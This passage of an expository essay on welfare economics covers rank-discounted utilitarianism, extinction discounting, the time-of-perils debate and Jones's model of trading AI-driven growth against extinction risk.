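If welfare never falls, sorting changes nothing, so the score is the same as under discounted utilitarianism. At β = 0.6, Steady still scores 5 and Sacrifice 5.2. When β is close to 0, almost only the worst-off generation counts, and when it is close to 1, all generations count nearly equally. The choice of β therefore limits how much a poor generation must give up for richer ones. Under the catching-up criterion, the first generation should accept 0 so that all others can rise from 5 to 5.1. Under rank-discounting, this sacrifice is an improvement only if β is above 0.98.

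### The axioms

Zuber and Asheim prove that rank-discounting, with an added rule for futures that cannot be sorted, is the only kind of ranking that meets these conditions:

- The ranking is complete and continuous, and raising utilities never makes a future worse.
- A constant future becomes worse if its first generation alone loses.
- Koopmans's separability and stationarity conditions hold among futures in which welfare never falls.
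- Strong anonymity holds.

Koopmans applied his conditions to all futures. Zuber and Asheim restrict them because, as in the earlier choice between (8, 4) and (5, 5), the right trade-off between two generations may depend on how well off later generations are. Someone might accept that (1, 4, 5, 5, …) is better than (2, 2, 5, 5, …) but deny that (1, 4, 2, 2, …) is better than (2, 2, 2, 2, …), because there the generation that gains becomes the best off. The change from (2, 2) to (1, 4) is an improvement in both cases under discounted utilitarianism with β = 0.6, but only in the first under rank-discounting.

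The proof begins with strong anonymity, which makes a future as good as the same future with its generations sorted from worst off to best off. Welfare never falls in the sorted version, so Koopmans's conditions apply to it and imply a discounted sum by nearly the same steps as before. The constant factor β now discounts generations by their rank in the welfare order.

The function also satisfies the Pigou-Dalton condition if it adds up utilities without transforming them. Zuber and Asheim allow the planner to transform them first, even in a way that makes an extra unit of welfare count for more at higher levels. The condition still holds if an extra unit never counts for more than 1/β times as much as it would at any lower level, which is about 1.67 times when β = 0.6.

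### Futures that cannot be sorted

Depletion (8, 4, 4, …) can't be sorted from worst off to best off, because the generation at 8 would have to come after infinitely many generations at 4. For such futures, Zuber and Asheim find the lowest level that utilities keep returning to or approach. They sort the generations below this level as usual and fill every remaining place with the level itself. In (9, 3, 7, 5, 7, 5, …) that level is 5 and only one generation is below it, so the score is 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 5 = 4.2. The generations at 7 and 9 don't affect the score. Depletion scores 4, because its level is 4 and no generation is below it.

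This follows from the axioms. By anonymity, Depletion is as good as a future with five generations at 4, then the one at 8, then 4 forever. That future cannot be better than one with five generations at 4 and everyone after them at 8, which can be sorted and scores 4.31. Starting with ten generations at 4 instead lowers the upper limit to 4.02. As the number of these generations grows, the limit approaches 4, so Depletion cannot score more than 4. *Justifying Social Discounting*, a 2010 working paper by Zuber and Asheim, extends this argument to futures whose utilities approach their lowest recurring level without reaching it.

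Weighting generations by how well off they are requires giving up part of the Pareto condition. Strong Pareto holds among futures whose generations can be sorted from worst off to best off, and a generation's gains count as long as only finitely many others are worse off. But (8, 4, 8, 4, …) ranks equal to (4, 4, 4, 4, …), although half the generations in the first future have twice as much.

Any function with strong anonymity has a problem of this kind if utility can take enough different levels. Zuber and Asheim adapt an example by Fleurbaey and Michel:

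x = (1/3, 2/3, 1/4, 3/4, 1/5, 4/5, …)

y = (1/4, 1/3, 1/5, 2/3, 1/6, 3/4, …)

Every generation is worse off in y than in x, so even weak Pareto ranks x above y. Yet y is a rearrangement of x. The welfare levels in x are …, 1/5, 1/4, 1/3, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5, …, with no highest or lowest level and one generation at each. In y, every generation moves down one level, so each level still has one generation.

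If the future is finite, a planner can sort every list of generations from worst off to best off, and rank-discounting then satisfies both strong Pareto and anonymity. In practice, most generations would still get very little weight. At β = 0.6, the ten worst-off generations carry 99.4% of the total weight, whether there are a hundred generations or 33,000. The number of generations can also reverse a ranking. With two generations, (3, 7) ranks above (4, 5). With two generations at each level, (3, 3, 7, 7) ranks below (4, 4, 5, 5), because the better-off generations have more generations below them. Raising β can correct for this if the planner has only divided the same history into shorter periods, but not if there are actually more generations.

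### The discount rate when the future is richer or poorer

Let R₁ be the rank of the present generation, Rₜ that of generation t, and ρ the rate at which weight falls from one rank to the next. For generations that carry any weight, Zuber and Asheim show that the consumption discount rate is approximately

r = ρ × (Rₜ − R₁)/(t − 1) + ηg

If consumption always grows, a generation's rank equals its date and the fraction is 1. The formula is then the Ramsey rule with ρ in place of δ. If generation t is poorer than the present one and η is positive, both terms are negative.

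Suppose each year counts as a generation, and take Nordhaus's values of 1.5% for ρ or δ and 2 for η. If consumption grows by 0.5% a year, both discounted utilitarianism and rank-discounting give a discount rate of 2.5%, so a dollar a century from now counts for about 8 cents. If consumption instead shrinks by 0.5% a year until the end of a finite future, that dollar counts for 61 cents under discounted utilitarianism, where the rate is 0.5%, and about 12 dollars under rank-discounting, where the rate is −2.5%.

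The value of a future dollar can also jump. As growth passes from just above zero to just below it, the generations' ranks all reverse, and the discount rate moves from +1.5% to −1.5%. This makes an extra dollar a century from now about 20 times as valuable. The score of the whole future doesn't jump, but a planner deciding on small projects would need to know whether long-run growth was positive or negative, even if it were tiny.

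Zuber and Asheim call one planner at least as averse to inequality as another if the first accepts every reduction in inequality that the second accepts. With the usual form of utility, this means the first planner's β is no higher than the second's and the first planner's η is no lower. Zuber and Asheim prove that the first planner discounts consumption at least as much as the second does when it goes to a richer generation, and at most as much when it goes to a poorer one.

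Rank-discounting changes the dispute between Stern and Nordhaus. Under discounted utilitarianism, a planner who cares about equality has reason to lower δ, to treat generations alike, and to raise η, to favour the poor, but these changes push the discount rate in opposite directions. Under rank-discounting, raising ρ and raising η both express aversion to inequality. A more egalitarian planner therefore favours Nordhaus's gradual policy if future generations will be richer despite climate change, and stronger action than Stern recommends if they will be poorer.

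In *Discounting and Inequality*, Nesje and Piacquadio separate impatience from aversion to inequality, so that a planner can choose the two independently. Their framework allows several attitudes to inequality, including concern for a generation's relative position.

### Richer or poorer successors after advanced AI

Zuber and Asheim's function can be applied to AI, though they do not discuss it. Suppose AI makes each generation up to the tenth slightly better off than the one before, and all later ones much better off. If β = 0.6, a unit of welfare for the tenth generation then counts for 0.6⁹, or about 1%, of a unit for the present one, so giving up benefits today to make these future generations even richer is rarely worthwhile.

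Now suppose AI damages institutions, so that each generation up to the tenth is slightly worse off than the one before, and later generations recover to a much higher level. The tenth generation is then the worst off, and the present one is the tenth worst off. A unit for the present generation counts for about 1% of a unit for the tenth, as long as the change is too small to alter the order of generations from worst to best off. Ordinary discounting gives the tenth generation 1% of the present one's weight in both cases.

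If the decline is permanent, the present generation's advantage over its successors has no weight. Boom (9, 9, 9, 4, 4, …) scores 4, as it does under the sustainable version.

A planner who doesn't know which future to expect can average the weights. With a 90% chance of the rising path and a 10% chance of the temporary decline, a unit for the tenth generation counts for about 12% of a unit for the present one. The small chance of decline makes the tenth generation's welfare about twelve times as important as it would be if prosperity were certain. A measure that helps that generation only in a decline keeps nearly all of the 12% weight, while measures that enrich already prosperous successors get much less.

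### A rich future with a poor minority

The case for discounting the welfare of richer successors depends on what "richer" means. Suppose everyone today has a welfare level of 5, while in every later generation 90% of people are at 10 and 10% are at 1. Each later generation then averages 9.1. A planner who ranks generations by their averages will discount all benefits to later generations, including benefits to the people at 1, who are far worse off than anyone today.

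The obvious correction is to divide each generation into ten equal groups and rank the groups instead of the generations' averages. β rises to 0.95 per group, so that moving down ten places reduces the weight as much as moving down one did before. This counts the poor minority but gives almost no weight to anyone else. In a future of 100 generations, the 99 poor groups take the first 99 places and carry 99.4% of the weight, while everyone alive today and the prosperous majority share the remaining 0.6%. If the future is endless, the poor groups carry all the weight, so the score is 1, and this future ranks below one in which everybody always lives at 2.

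A less extreme method is to summarise each generation in one figure that penalises inequality. For instance, a planner can use the level that, if everyone in the generation had it, would be as good as the actual distribution, given a curvature η. At η = 2 this level is 5.3 for the later generations, so they count as slightly better off than today's and the planner discounts their welfare. At η = 3 it is 3.0, so they count as worse off and the discount becomes a premium.

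Stronger aversion to inequality can therefore lower the discount rate even when average welfare rises. Zuber and Asheim's theorem still holds, because it takes one figure per generation as given. But anyone who uses it to justify discounting the welfare of AI-enriched successors must also assume that the wealth reaches nearly all of them. Zuber and Asheim come close to this point when they note that consumption could decline in some poor countries exposed to climate change, and that the discount rate for such a decline would be negative.

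### Seven criteria in three growth models

Asheim (2016), in *Sustainable growth*, judged seven welfare functions by the choices they lead to in standard models of the economy, rather than by their axioms. He first adjusted the functions to agree in one case and then changed the case.

He began with the AK model, in which each unit of capital becomes A units one generation later, however much capital there already is. Suppose that A is 2 and that people think welfare should grow by 25% per generation, which requires them to save a quarter of net output. Roemer's rule selects this path if its growth rate is 25%. Undiscounted utilitarianism selects it if η = ln 2 / ln 1.25, or about 3.1. With β = 0.8, the other five criteria select it if η = (ln 2 + ln 0.8) / ln 1.25, or about 2.1. Their η is lower because discounting already reduces saving, so less curvature is needed to select the same path.

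If A falls to 1.2 and the other settings stay the same, undiscounted utilitarianism chooses growth of 6% per generation, and discounted utilitarianism chooses a decline of 2%. Sustainable discounted utilitarianism, rank-discounting and the Calvo criterion keep welfare constant. Chichilnisky's function has no best plan, and Roemer's rule has no solution because welfare cannot grow by 25% when capital grows by at most 20%.

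Asheim judged the results by four properties. A criterion should select a single plan that later generations will follow, and that plan should waste nothing, grow at a rate that responds to circumstances, and not leave later generations worse off than the present one. He also applied the criteria to the Ramsey model, where capital becomes less productive as it accumulates, and to a model where production needs an exhaustible resource.

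| Criterion | AK model | Ramsey model | Resource model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roemer's rule | Growth rate never responds; no solution at low returns | No solution | No solution |
| Undiscounted utilitarianism | Passes | Passes if capital's share of output is high enough | Passes if capital's share is high and the resource's share low |
| Discounted utilitarianism | Welfare declines at low returns | Welfare declines if capital starts high | Welfare declines towards zero |
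| Chichilnisky's function | No best plan at low returns | No best plan | No best plan |
| Sustainable discounted utilitarianism | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Rank-discounted utilitarianism | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Calvo criterion | Passes | Passes | Passes |

Undiscounted utilitarianism fails when it requires so much saving that capital accumulates without ever being turned into consumption. In a version of the Ramsey model, a best plan exists only if capital's share of output is above 1/η. With the example's η of 3.1, the share must be above about 0.32, which is close to the one-third that economists often assume.

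The last three criteria lead to the same path because people in these models can always postpone consumption without loss. If a plan has a rich generation before a poor one, they can reverse the order and have something left over. The best plan therefore has the highest discounted sum of any plan in which welfare never falls. In the resource model, the Calvo criterion leads to this path only as an equilibrium between generations, because later generations might not follow the plan it ranks best, if such a plan exists.

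The tie also shows that we can learn little about rank-discounting in particular from the test. Asheim points out that if saved goods lose value, rank-discounting can allow a generation to live better than a later one. Suppose there are only two generations, the first has 12 units, and half of whatever it saves is lost. With utility equal to consumption and β = 0.6, rank-discounting prefers (12, 0) to (4, 4). Asheim thinks that sustainable discounted utilitarianism and the Calvo criterion fit Roemer's view better, since Roemer wants growth to come from people's willingness to make sacrifices for their descendants.

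The fourth property also favours the functions that economists designed to protect later generations, and Asheim says that he supports it. He assumes a constant population, no inequality within generations and no chance of extinction, and he warns that the results may change without these assumptions. Asheim and Zuber have extended rank-discounting to populations that vary in size.

Even where rank-discounting passes, its aversion to inequality can limit growth. In the Ramsey model, growth stops once the return on extra capital no longer makes up for the discount. That return is 25% per generation at β = 0.8 and 67% at β = 0.6. A more egalitarian society, with a lower β, therefore stops saving earlier and leaves all its descendants permanently poorer than they could have been.

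### When later planners change the plan

A generation's rank depends on which other generations are in the list, so a planner's ranking of the options can change when a generation drops out. Suppose the present generation lives at level 5, every generation from the fourth on lives at level 10, and the planner has to choose levels for the second and third.

| Levels of generations 2 and 3 | Score when generation 1 chooses | Score when generation 2 chooses |
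|---|---|---|
| 4 and 6 | 5.82 | 6.64 |
| 3 and 8 | 5.71 | 6.72 |

The first planner chooses 4 and 6, but one generation later a planner with the same β prefers 3 and 8. The first planner's generation ranks between the other two, so the third generation's welfare gets an extra discount. That discount no longer applies when the second planner chooses, because the first planner's generation is then in the past.

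Other ways of treating generations equally have the same difficulty. In *How stationarity contradicts intergenerational equity*, Asheim, Banerjee and Mitra (2020) prove that no numerical function can satisfy both stationarity and anonymity if it also meets three weak conditions. The conditions are that raising utilities never makes a future worse, that a constant future becomes worse if only its first generation is made worse off, and that there is a limit on how often the values of constant futures jump.

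One remedy is to keep past generations in the list. The second planner would then still count the generation at 5 and keep to the original plan. The drawback is that the welfare of the dead affects what the living should do. This drawback is limited, because past generations who were poorer than everyone still to come don't change the choice. They raise all future ranks equally. But under the rule that counts only the worst-off generation, a single past generation poorer than all later ones would make every future equally good.

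Alternatively, each planner can consider only the future and choose the best plan that later planners will follow. Asheim and colleagues study this in the Ramsey model as a game between generations. They look for an equilibrium, a rule for consumption that no generation wants to depart from as long as all later ones follow it. In this model, the best plan under rank-discounting is such an equilibrium.

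But there are also much worse equilibria. In one of them, each generation consumes all of its output and a fixed share of the remaining capital, so welfare eventually approaches zero. No single generation can prevent this, because its successors would use up whatever it saved. Since the score depends only on the level that welfare approaches, a generation can't change the score by saving, so it has no reason to save.

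To exclude such outcomes, Asheim and his co-authors use a stricter requirement called revision-proofness, which roughly rules out plans that a generation and its successors would all agree to replace. In the Ramsey model, only the best plan remains. This solves the problem for generations that can count on one another to replace a bad plan. But under rank-discounting, a generation that expects its successors to squander what it leaves them still gains nothing by being the only one to save.

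## Discounting for the chance of extinction

A planner who gives every generation equal weight may still discount the future, because later generations might never exist. Suppose humanity ends after generation T, and the planner adds up the utilities of everyone who has lived by then. Nobody knows T, so the planner averages this total over all the possible endings. Generation t contributes to the total only if T is at least t, so in the average its utility gets multiplied by the probability that humanity lasts that long:

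W = sum over t of Sₜ × uₜ

Here Sₜ is the chance of survival given by the four-factor formula, and uₜ is the utility that generation t will have if it exists. If the extinction hazard is a constant h per year, then Sₜ = exp(−ht). The result is discounted utilitarianism with h in place of δ, which economists call extinction discounting.

The weights now come from probabilities instead of a moral judgment about dates. The streams (3, 7) and (7, 3) get different scores because the second generation might never exist. If both generations live, the planner regards the two outcomes as equally good. In the running examples, the formula ranks Sacrifice above Steady if each generation has more than an even chance of being followed by another. It ranks Depletion above Steady only if the risk of extinction per generation is more than one in four.

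Stern set δ at 0.1% per year to account for the chance of extinction. This rate implies a 9.5% chance of extinction per century and an expected future of 1,000 years. Someone who finds it too high or too low disagrees with him about how likely extinction is.

### An equal chance of being anyone

Chichilnisky, Stern and the economist Peter Hammond derived this function from a thought experiment about impartiality. In it, a benefactor will become one of the people affected by a choice, with an equal chance of becoming each of them. With n people, each has probability 1/n, so the benefactor's expected utility is the average utility. William Vickrey and John Harsanyi had used this device to argue for utilitarianism. This device fails when generations continue forever, because probabilities must sum to 1, and infinitely many equal ones sum to either zero or infinity.

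In *Fundamental Utilitarianism and Intergenerational Equity with Extinction Discounting*, Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern (2020) therefore make the probabilities equal only on the condition that a person's generation comes into existence. Someone in generation t gets the probability k × Sₜ. Dividing this by Sₜ, the chance that the generation exists, gives the same k for everyone. The probabilities must add up to 1:

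k × (S₁N₁ + S₂N₂ + S₃N₃ + …) = 1

The theorem's first condition is that the sum in brackets, the expected number of people who will ever live, is finite. Otherwise no suitable k exists. The second is that utility has an upper and a lower limit. Without these limits, the expected total could be infinite even with a finite expected population, for example if utility grew by 0.2% a year forever while the hazard was 0.1%. When both conditions hold, and never existing counts as zero, the benefactor ranks policies by the expected total of extinction-discounted utility. This ranking is complete and continuous, and every generation with a chance of existing affects it. The impossibility theorems for infinite streams don't apply to it because it covers only futures whose expected population is finite.

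The ranking also avoids the reversals that Lloyd's weights produce, even if the hazard changes over time. Its weights depend on the calendar date rather than on how many years separate people from whoever is choosing. Suppose a planner today prefers saving 140 people in year 225 to saving 100 in year 200. If humanity reaches year 200, the planner divides all later weights by S₂₀₀. This leaves their ratios unchanged, so the preference stays the same.

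Chichilnisky and colleagues consider a background hazard that never disappears, from asteroids, supervolcanoes, gamma-ray bursts and the ageing of the Sun. Much of the danger from AI may instead come during a transition, when people first build systems more capable than themselves. If the hazard dropped to zero afterwards, Sₜ would stop falling, the expected population would be infinite, and no suitable k would exist.

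Physics probably prevents humanity from lasting forever. Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023) estimates that the Sun could make Earth uninhabitable as early as about 500 million years from now, and that the last stars will burn out in about 100 trillion years. The first condition then holds, but the expected population can differ enormously depending on which limit applies. If a planner instead allows some probability that extinction never comes, the function needs an extra term for the long run, weighted by that probability. The weight λ in Chichilnisky's earlier function can then be read as the chance that humanity lasts forever.

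### A permanent danger and a temporary one

Two hypothetical hazard paths show how much the discount for extinction depends on the risk after the transition. In the first, the hazard is 1% a year forever. In the second, it is 1% a year for 20 years and 0.001% a year after that.

| | 1% a year forever | 1% for 20 years, then 0.001% |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of extinction in the first 20 years | 18% | 18% |
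| Expected length of the future | 100 years | about 81,900 years |
| Gain from cutting the 20-year risk by one percentage point | about 1 year | about 1,000 years |

With a constant hazard, the expected length is 1/h, or 100 years. On the second path, the dangerous period contributes about 18 expected years. Humanity then has about an 81.9% chance of reaching the safe period, where it can expect another 100,000 years, so that period contributes about 81,900 expected years.

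Cutting the 20-year risk by one percentage point raises the chance of reaching year 20 by 0.01. From that point, humanity can expect 100 more years on the first path and 100,000 on the second, so the cut adds about one expected year on the first and 1,000 on the second. People living through the first 20 years would face the same danger on both paths. Yet if utility is constant over time, giving up one year's utility now would be worthwhile on the first path only if it cut the risk by at least about one percentage point, while on the second a cut of about a thousandth of a point would be enough.

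### Will the danger pass?

Thorstad (2023) argues in *High risk, low reward* that a high risk of extinction can weaken the case for spending more to reduce it. People who think the risk is high usually draw the opposite conclusion. Thorstad starts with a model of Ord's in which every century has value v and carries the same extinction risk r. The expected value of the future after this century is then v(1 − r)/r, which is 4v if r is 20% and 999v if r is 0.1%.

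Suppose someone cuts this century's extinction risk r by a fraction f, so that with f = 10% a risk of 20% becomes 18%. The chance of survival rises by f × r. If each century is worth v, surviving is worth v/r, which counts this century plus all those expected to follow. The cut is therefore worth fr × v/r = fv, which does not depend on r. Removing a tenth of the risk is worth a tenth of a century whether the risk was 20% or 2%, because a higher risk makes the cut more likely to save the future but shortens that future in the same proportion. A cut of one percentage point is worth less when the risk is higher, falling from half a century at 2% to a twentieth of a century at 20%.

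Assuming that later centuries are more valuable adds less to the value of reducing extinction risk when that risk is high. Suppose the value of a century grows in proportion to its number, so that the tenth is worth ten times the first. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is then worth 50 times the value of the present century if the risk is 0.2% per century, but only half its value if the risk is 20%. Thorstad also considers a measure that removes a tenth of the risk in every century, forever. If the risk is 20% and all centuries are equally valuable, this measure is worth five-ninths of the present century.

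Someone who thinks the risk of extinction is high can still give the far future substantial weight by accepting the "time of perils" hypothesis, which Thorstad traces to the astronomer Carl Sagan. On this hypothesis, humanity is passing through a dangerous period and will be much safer if it survives. In this table from *High risk, low reward*, the risk is 20% per century during the dangerous period, and the entries give the value of removing a tenth of this century's risk, as a multiple of the value of the present century.

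| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

Reducing extinction risk now has large value only if the dangerous period is short and the risk afterwards is very low. If the risk is 20% per century for 50 centuries, the chance of surviving them all is about 1 in 70,000, so it hardly matters how safe the world would be afterwards. Thorstad compares this with a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. The person should do almost anything to survive if the danger lasts a weekend, but if it lasts a year, it makes more sense to enjoy the time that is left.

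The dispute is therefore mostly about whether risk will fall, and why. Ord hopes that humanity will grow wiser and acquire virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad finds this too vague to support a drop of the required size. For example, he doubts that unity would reduce risk enough. India and China each contain more than 15% of the world's people, so the government of a united world would be responsible for less than seven times as many people as either country's government is now, and he thinks risk would have to fall by a much larger factor.

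Aschenbrenner (2020), in *Existential risk and growth*, proposes an economic mechanism in which consumption creates risk and spending on safety reduces it. As people become richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose, so they move workers and research into safety. With moderate parameters, risk first rises and then falls. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the hypothesis, but he has two doubts. First, pessimists mostly fear technologies such as AI and engineered pathogens, and consumption is not the main source of those risks. Safety research can even create new dangers, since a system that deflects asteroids away from Earth could also steer them towards it. Second, the model assumes that society allocates its resources optimally, whereas in practice each country would like others to pay for the world's safety.

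Later versions of the work partly answer these objections. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) adds that faster technological progress shortens the time humanity spends at each dangerous level of technology, with an exception for extreme policy failures. The next version (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) also allows progress to lower risk by bringing technical solutions sooner. That weakens the objection about consumption but does little to resolve the doubt about governments, because wealth makes people willing to pay for safety without making them cooperate.

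Thorstad deliberately leaves out the argument that AI itself could end the dangerous period, for instance by putting civilization under a single power able to control all other risks. The 20-year path above depends on something like this, so his objections do not refute it. But long survival under such a power would be worth little if people's lives were barely worth living.

A planner who is unsure who is right can weight each view by its probability. If there is a 10% chance that the danger is temporary rather than permanent, cutting the 20-year risk by one percentage point adds about 101 expected years. If the chance is only 1%, the same cut still adds about 11. Thorstad's conclusion therefore holds only if the planner is nearly certain that the danger will last, and his criticisms of the arguments for a safer future cannot justify that much confidence. But nearly all of those 11 years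 come from a scenario that the planner considers very unlikely.

### Hazards that policy can change

Chichilnisky and colleagues assume that human action hardly affects the hazard. This is reasonable for natural risks, but these seem to be a small part of the total. As *High risk, low reward* reports, Ord puts natural risk over the next century at 1 in 10,000, and the risk of existential catastrophe from all causes at 1 in 6. (An existential catastrophe kills everyone or permanently destroys humanity's prospects.) The natural risk corresponds to a discount rate of about 0.0001% a year, a thousandth of Stern's figure. If Ord is roughly right, almost all the risk behind Stern's 0.1% depends on what people do.

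Treating that part as a fixed discount rate leads to serious mistakes. Suppose the hazard is 0.2% a year, and a safety programme would halve it but lower everyone's utility by 1% forever. An official who keeps discounting at 0.2% ignores the reduction in hazard, compares 500 expected years at full utility with 500 at 99%, and rejects the programme. But the programme doubles the expected length of the future to 1,000 years, which at 99% utility are worth 990 years at full utility.

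The official therefore has to work out the survival probabilities separately for each policy. A hazard can serve as an ordinary discount rate for choices that don't change it, such as whether to build a bridge. Even then, the official should not assume that today's hazard will last. On the path with 20 dangerous years, welfare 1,000 years from now has a weight of 0.81. Applying the initial 1% hazard to the whole period would make that weight about 18,000 times too small.

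### The Paradox of Doom

Growiec and Prettner ask what happens to people's patience when they come to believe that extinction is more likely. They include the yearly probability m that an individual dies while humanity survives, and the birth rate b. The discount factors are:

| Whose utility counts | Discount factor | With constant population |
|---|---|---|
| One selfish individual | (1 − h)(1 − m) | (1 − h)(1 − m) |
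| A dynasty | (1 − h)(1 − m)(1 + b) | 1 − h |
| A genetic lineage | (1 − h)(1 − m)(1 + b)^α | (1 − h)(1 − m)^(1 − α) |
| All humanity, in the long run | (1 − h)(1 − m)(1 + b) | 1 − h |

The exponent α lies between 0 and 1 because a child carries only about half of a parent's genes. A selfish individual has no reason to distinguish between dying alone and dying with everyone else. For a dynasty of constant size, births make up for ordinary deaths but not for extinction. Suppose m is 1.25% and the perceived extinction hazard rises from 0.1% to 1%. The individual's discount rate rises from 1.3% to 2.2%, while the dynasty's rises tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%.

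The sum for all humanity reaches its long-run factor gradually because Growiec and Prettner set the number of people born in each period equal to the size of the population. With a constant population N₀, the number of people in the sum therefore grows from N₀ towards N₀/m. If they counted each living person once per period, the factor would be 1 − h from the start.

Their paradox is that people who acknowledge a greater danger become less willing to invest in the future, including in preventing extinction, so the danger remains. They make an exception for measures that people believe will lower the hazard, since people can approve such a measure and revise their expectations at the same time. This exception covers almost every measure worth considering, because preventing extinction means lowering the hazard. The paradox therefore applies mainly to slow measures. If safety research takes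 50 years to produce results and the hazard is 1% a year in the meantime, there is only a 61% chance that anyone will be alive to use them.

Growiec and Prettner also use the mechanism to explain why societies spend so little on preventing catastrophes. This explanation is doubtful. The average discount rates they cite are about 33% a year in experiments and about 5% in models of whole economies, so an extra percentage point for extinction would change little. They also write that politicians seem to act as if the hazard were close to zero. If so, awareness of the danger cannot explain why governments are impatient now.

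### Effects that fade while humanity survives

Even if humanity survives for a very long time, today's choices may make no lasting difference to it. Tarsney models this with "exogenous nullifying events", which wipe out the effect of an earlier action. If they happen at a constant rate φ, the chance that an effect remains after t years is exp(−φt).

Two kinds of event can nullify the benefits of preventing extinction. A later catastrophe could kill everyone anyway, or another intelligent species could have taken humanity's place if humanity had died out. Similarly, a later government might repeal a political reform, or might have introduced it anyway. If a reform's effects fade at 1% a year, its benefits last less than 100 years on average, even if humanity can expect to survive for 81,900 years.

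Fading has the same mathematical form as extinction discounting, but it doesn't belong in the social welfare function. People in the year 5000 count in full if they exist, even if nothing done today can predictably affect their welfare. The extinction hazard affects how much welfare we expect the future to contain, while φ affects how much of that welfare a particular choice can change. A planner who gives future people less weight because the future is hard to predict will also undervalue the few actions whose effects do last.

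Tarsney compares two ways of spending a million dollars. The money could fund public health programmes in poor countries, which would produce about 10,000 years of healthy life, or it could go towards reducing the risk that humanity dies out within the next thousand years. Tarsney makes the deliberately pessimistic assumption that the chance of survival would rise by one percentage point if everyone alive worked on nothing else for the whole thousand years. On that assumption, a million dollars raises the chance of survival by 2 in 100 trillion.

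If people stay on Earth and later life is about as good as today's, reducing extinction risk is the better use of the money only if φ is below about one event in 80 million years. If people begin to settle other stars in a thousand years, travelling at a tenth of the speed of light, the threshold rises to about one event in 7,400 years. The thresholds also depend heavily on the pessimistic assumption. Even without space travel, the threshold is about one event in 170 years with an increase of 1 in 10 billion and a hundred times as much value on Earth each year.

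Tarsney keeps φ constant, partly because the model's far future begins only after a thousand years, when any time of perils may well be over. But nobody knows what φ will be. In the version with space settlement, lowering it from 1 in 100 a year to 1 in 100 million raises the value of the million dollars by more than 17 orders of magnitude. When a planner averages over possible rates, the lowest ones account for most of the expected value, even if the planner thinks they are improbable. Tarsney concludes that the case for focusing on the far future looks robust for someone who simply maximizes expected value, but that on some plausible views of the world it depends on tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs.

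## Trading faster growth against the risk of extinction from AI

The advanced AI systems that could make people much richer might also kill everyone, so choices that change the extinction risk also change economic growth. Economists have modeled this trade-off with social welfare functions. Their parameter values are illustrative, because nobody has measured the growth or the risk. The models still show which features of a welfare function matter for the choice, and curvature (η) often matters more than the rate of pure time preference (δ).

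### How long to run a dangerous technology

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that society can run for T years. Each year of use raises consumption per person at a rate g and carries an extinction hazard h. To keep the problem simple, all the growth and all the danger arrive at once, and survivors then consume c = c₀ × exp(gT) every year forever. With a constant population N, expected welfare is

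W = exp(−hT) × (N/δ) × u(c)

The first factor is the chance of survival, the second is the discounted number of life-years in the future, and the third is the utility of one such year. Running the AI slightly longer shrinks the first factor at the rate h. It raises the third at the rate g × c × u′(c)/u(c), where u′(c) is the utility of an extra unit of consumption. The planner should continue as long as the gain exceeds the loss, which means as long as

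v(c) < g/h, where v(c) = u(c)/(c × u′(c))

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption.

Neither N nor δ appears in this rule, because extinction destroys the same future that growth improves. A planner who thinks a million years are at stake would lose more from extinction than one who cares only about the next fifty, but would also gain more from growth, since each of those years would be richer. This result assumes that stopping the AI means giving up the growth forever. If people could get the same growth later by a safer route, stopping would only delay it, and the length of the future would matter.

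American regulators value the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left at about $10 million, or $250,000 a year. That is roughly six times average annual consumption, so Jones starts with v, the value of a year of life relative to consumption, at 6. If the AI raises growth (g) to 10% a year with a 1% annual risk of extinction (h), g/h is 10, and the planner should run the AI until v reaches 10. How long this takes depends on the curvature of utility.

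- With logarithmic utility (η = 1), v equals 6 + ln(c/c₀). Consumption has to grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, which takes 40 years. The chance of extinction over that time is 33%.
- With η = 2, v equals 7c/c₀ − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption is 1.57 times its starting level. This takes 4.5 years, and the chance of extinction is 4%.
- With η = 3, consumption rises by only 27% in 2.4 years, at a 2% risk.

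If the hazard is 2% a year instead, g/h is 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so it is best to stop at once, whatever η is. Stopping at once becomes the best choice when the hazard reaches 1.67%. Jones calls his two hazard rates "completely made up", and experts' estimates differ by far more than these two rates do. With logarithmic utility, a planner who can't tell whether the hazard is 1% or 2% therefore can't tell whether to run the AI for 40 years or not at all.

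The value of 6 is also an average for the United States. With η = 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American has a v of 2.5 and should accept a hazard of up to 4% a year, while someone who consumes twice as much as the average has a v of 13 and should accept only about 0.8%. If poorer people share in the growth, a planner who uses the American average will be too cautious for most of the world's population.

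### Why infinite consumption may be worth little

When η is above 1, utility has a ceiling. Jones sets the utility of death at zero and adds a constant to the utility of consumption so that living is better than dying. With η = 2 and his value of life, utility today is 6 and the ceiling is 7, so even infinite consumption would raise utility by only a sixth. Logarithmic utility has no ceiling, so further growth can always justify further risk.

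His second model tests this with a single gamble. Adopting AI kills everyone at once with probability x. If people survive, consumption either grows at 10% a year or becomes infinite immediately, the extreme case of a technological singularity. Without AI, it grows at 2% a year. The population grows at the birth rate b minus the death rate m, so the planner in effect discounts a year's utility per person at δ − b + m, which Jones sets at 2%. The table shows the highest x worth accepting. In the last two columns, AI also cuts yearly mortality from 1% to 0.5%.

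| η | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, longer lives | Infinite consumption, longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

If consumption would otherwise stay at today's level, moving from 6 to the ceiling of 7 would justify a one-in-seven risk of extinction. But ordinary growth also moves people towards the ceiling, and at these rates it halves the advantage of getting there immediately, which reduces the justifiable risk to 7.1%.

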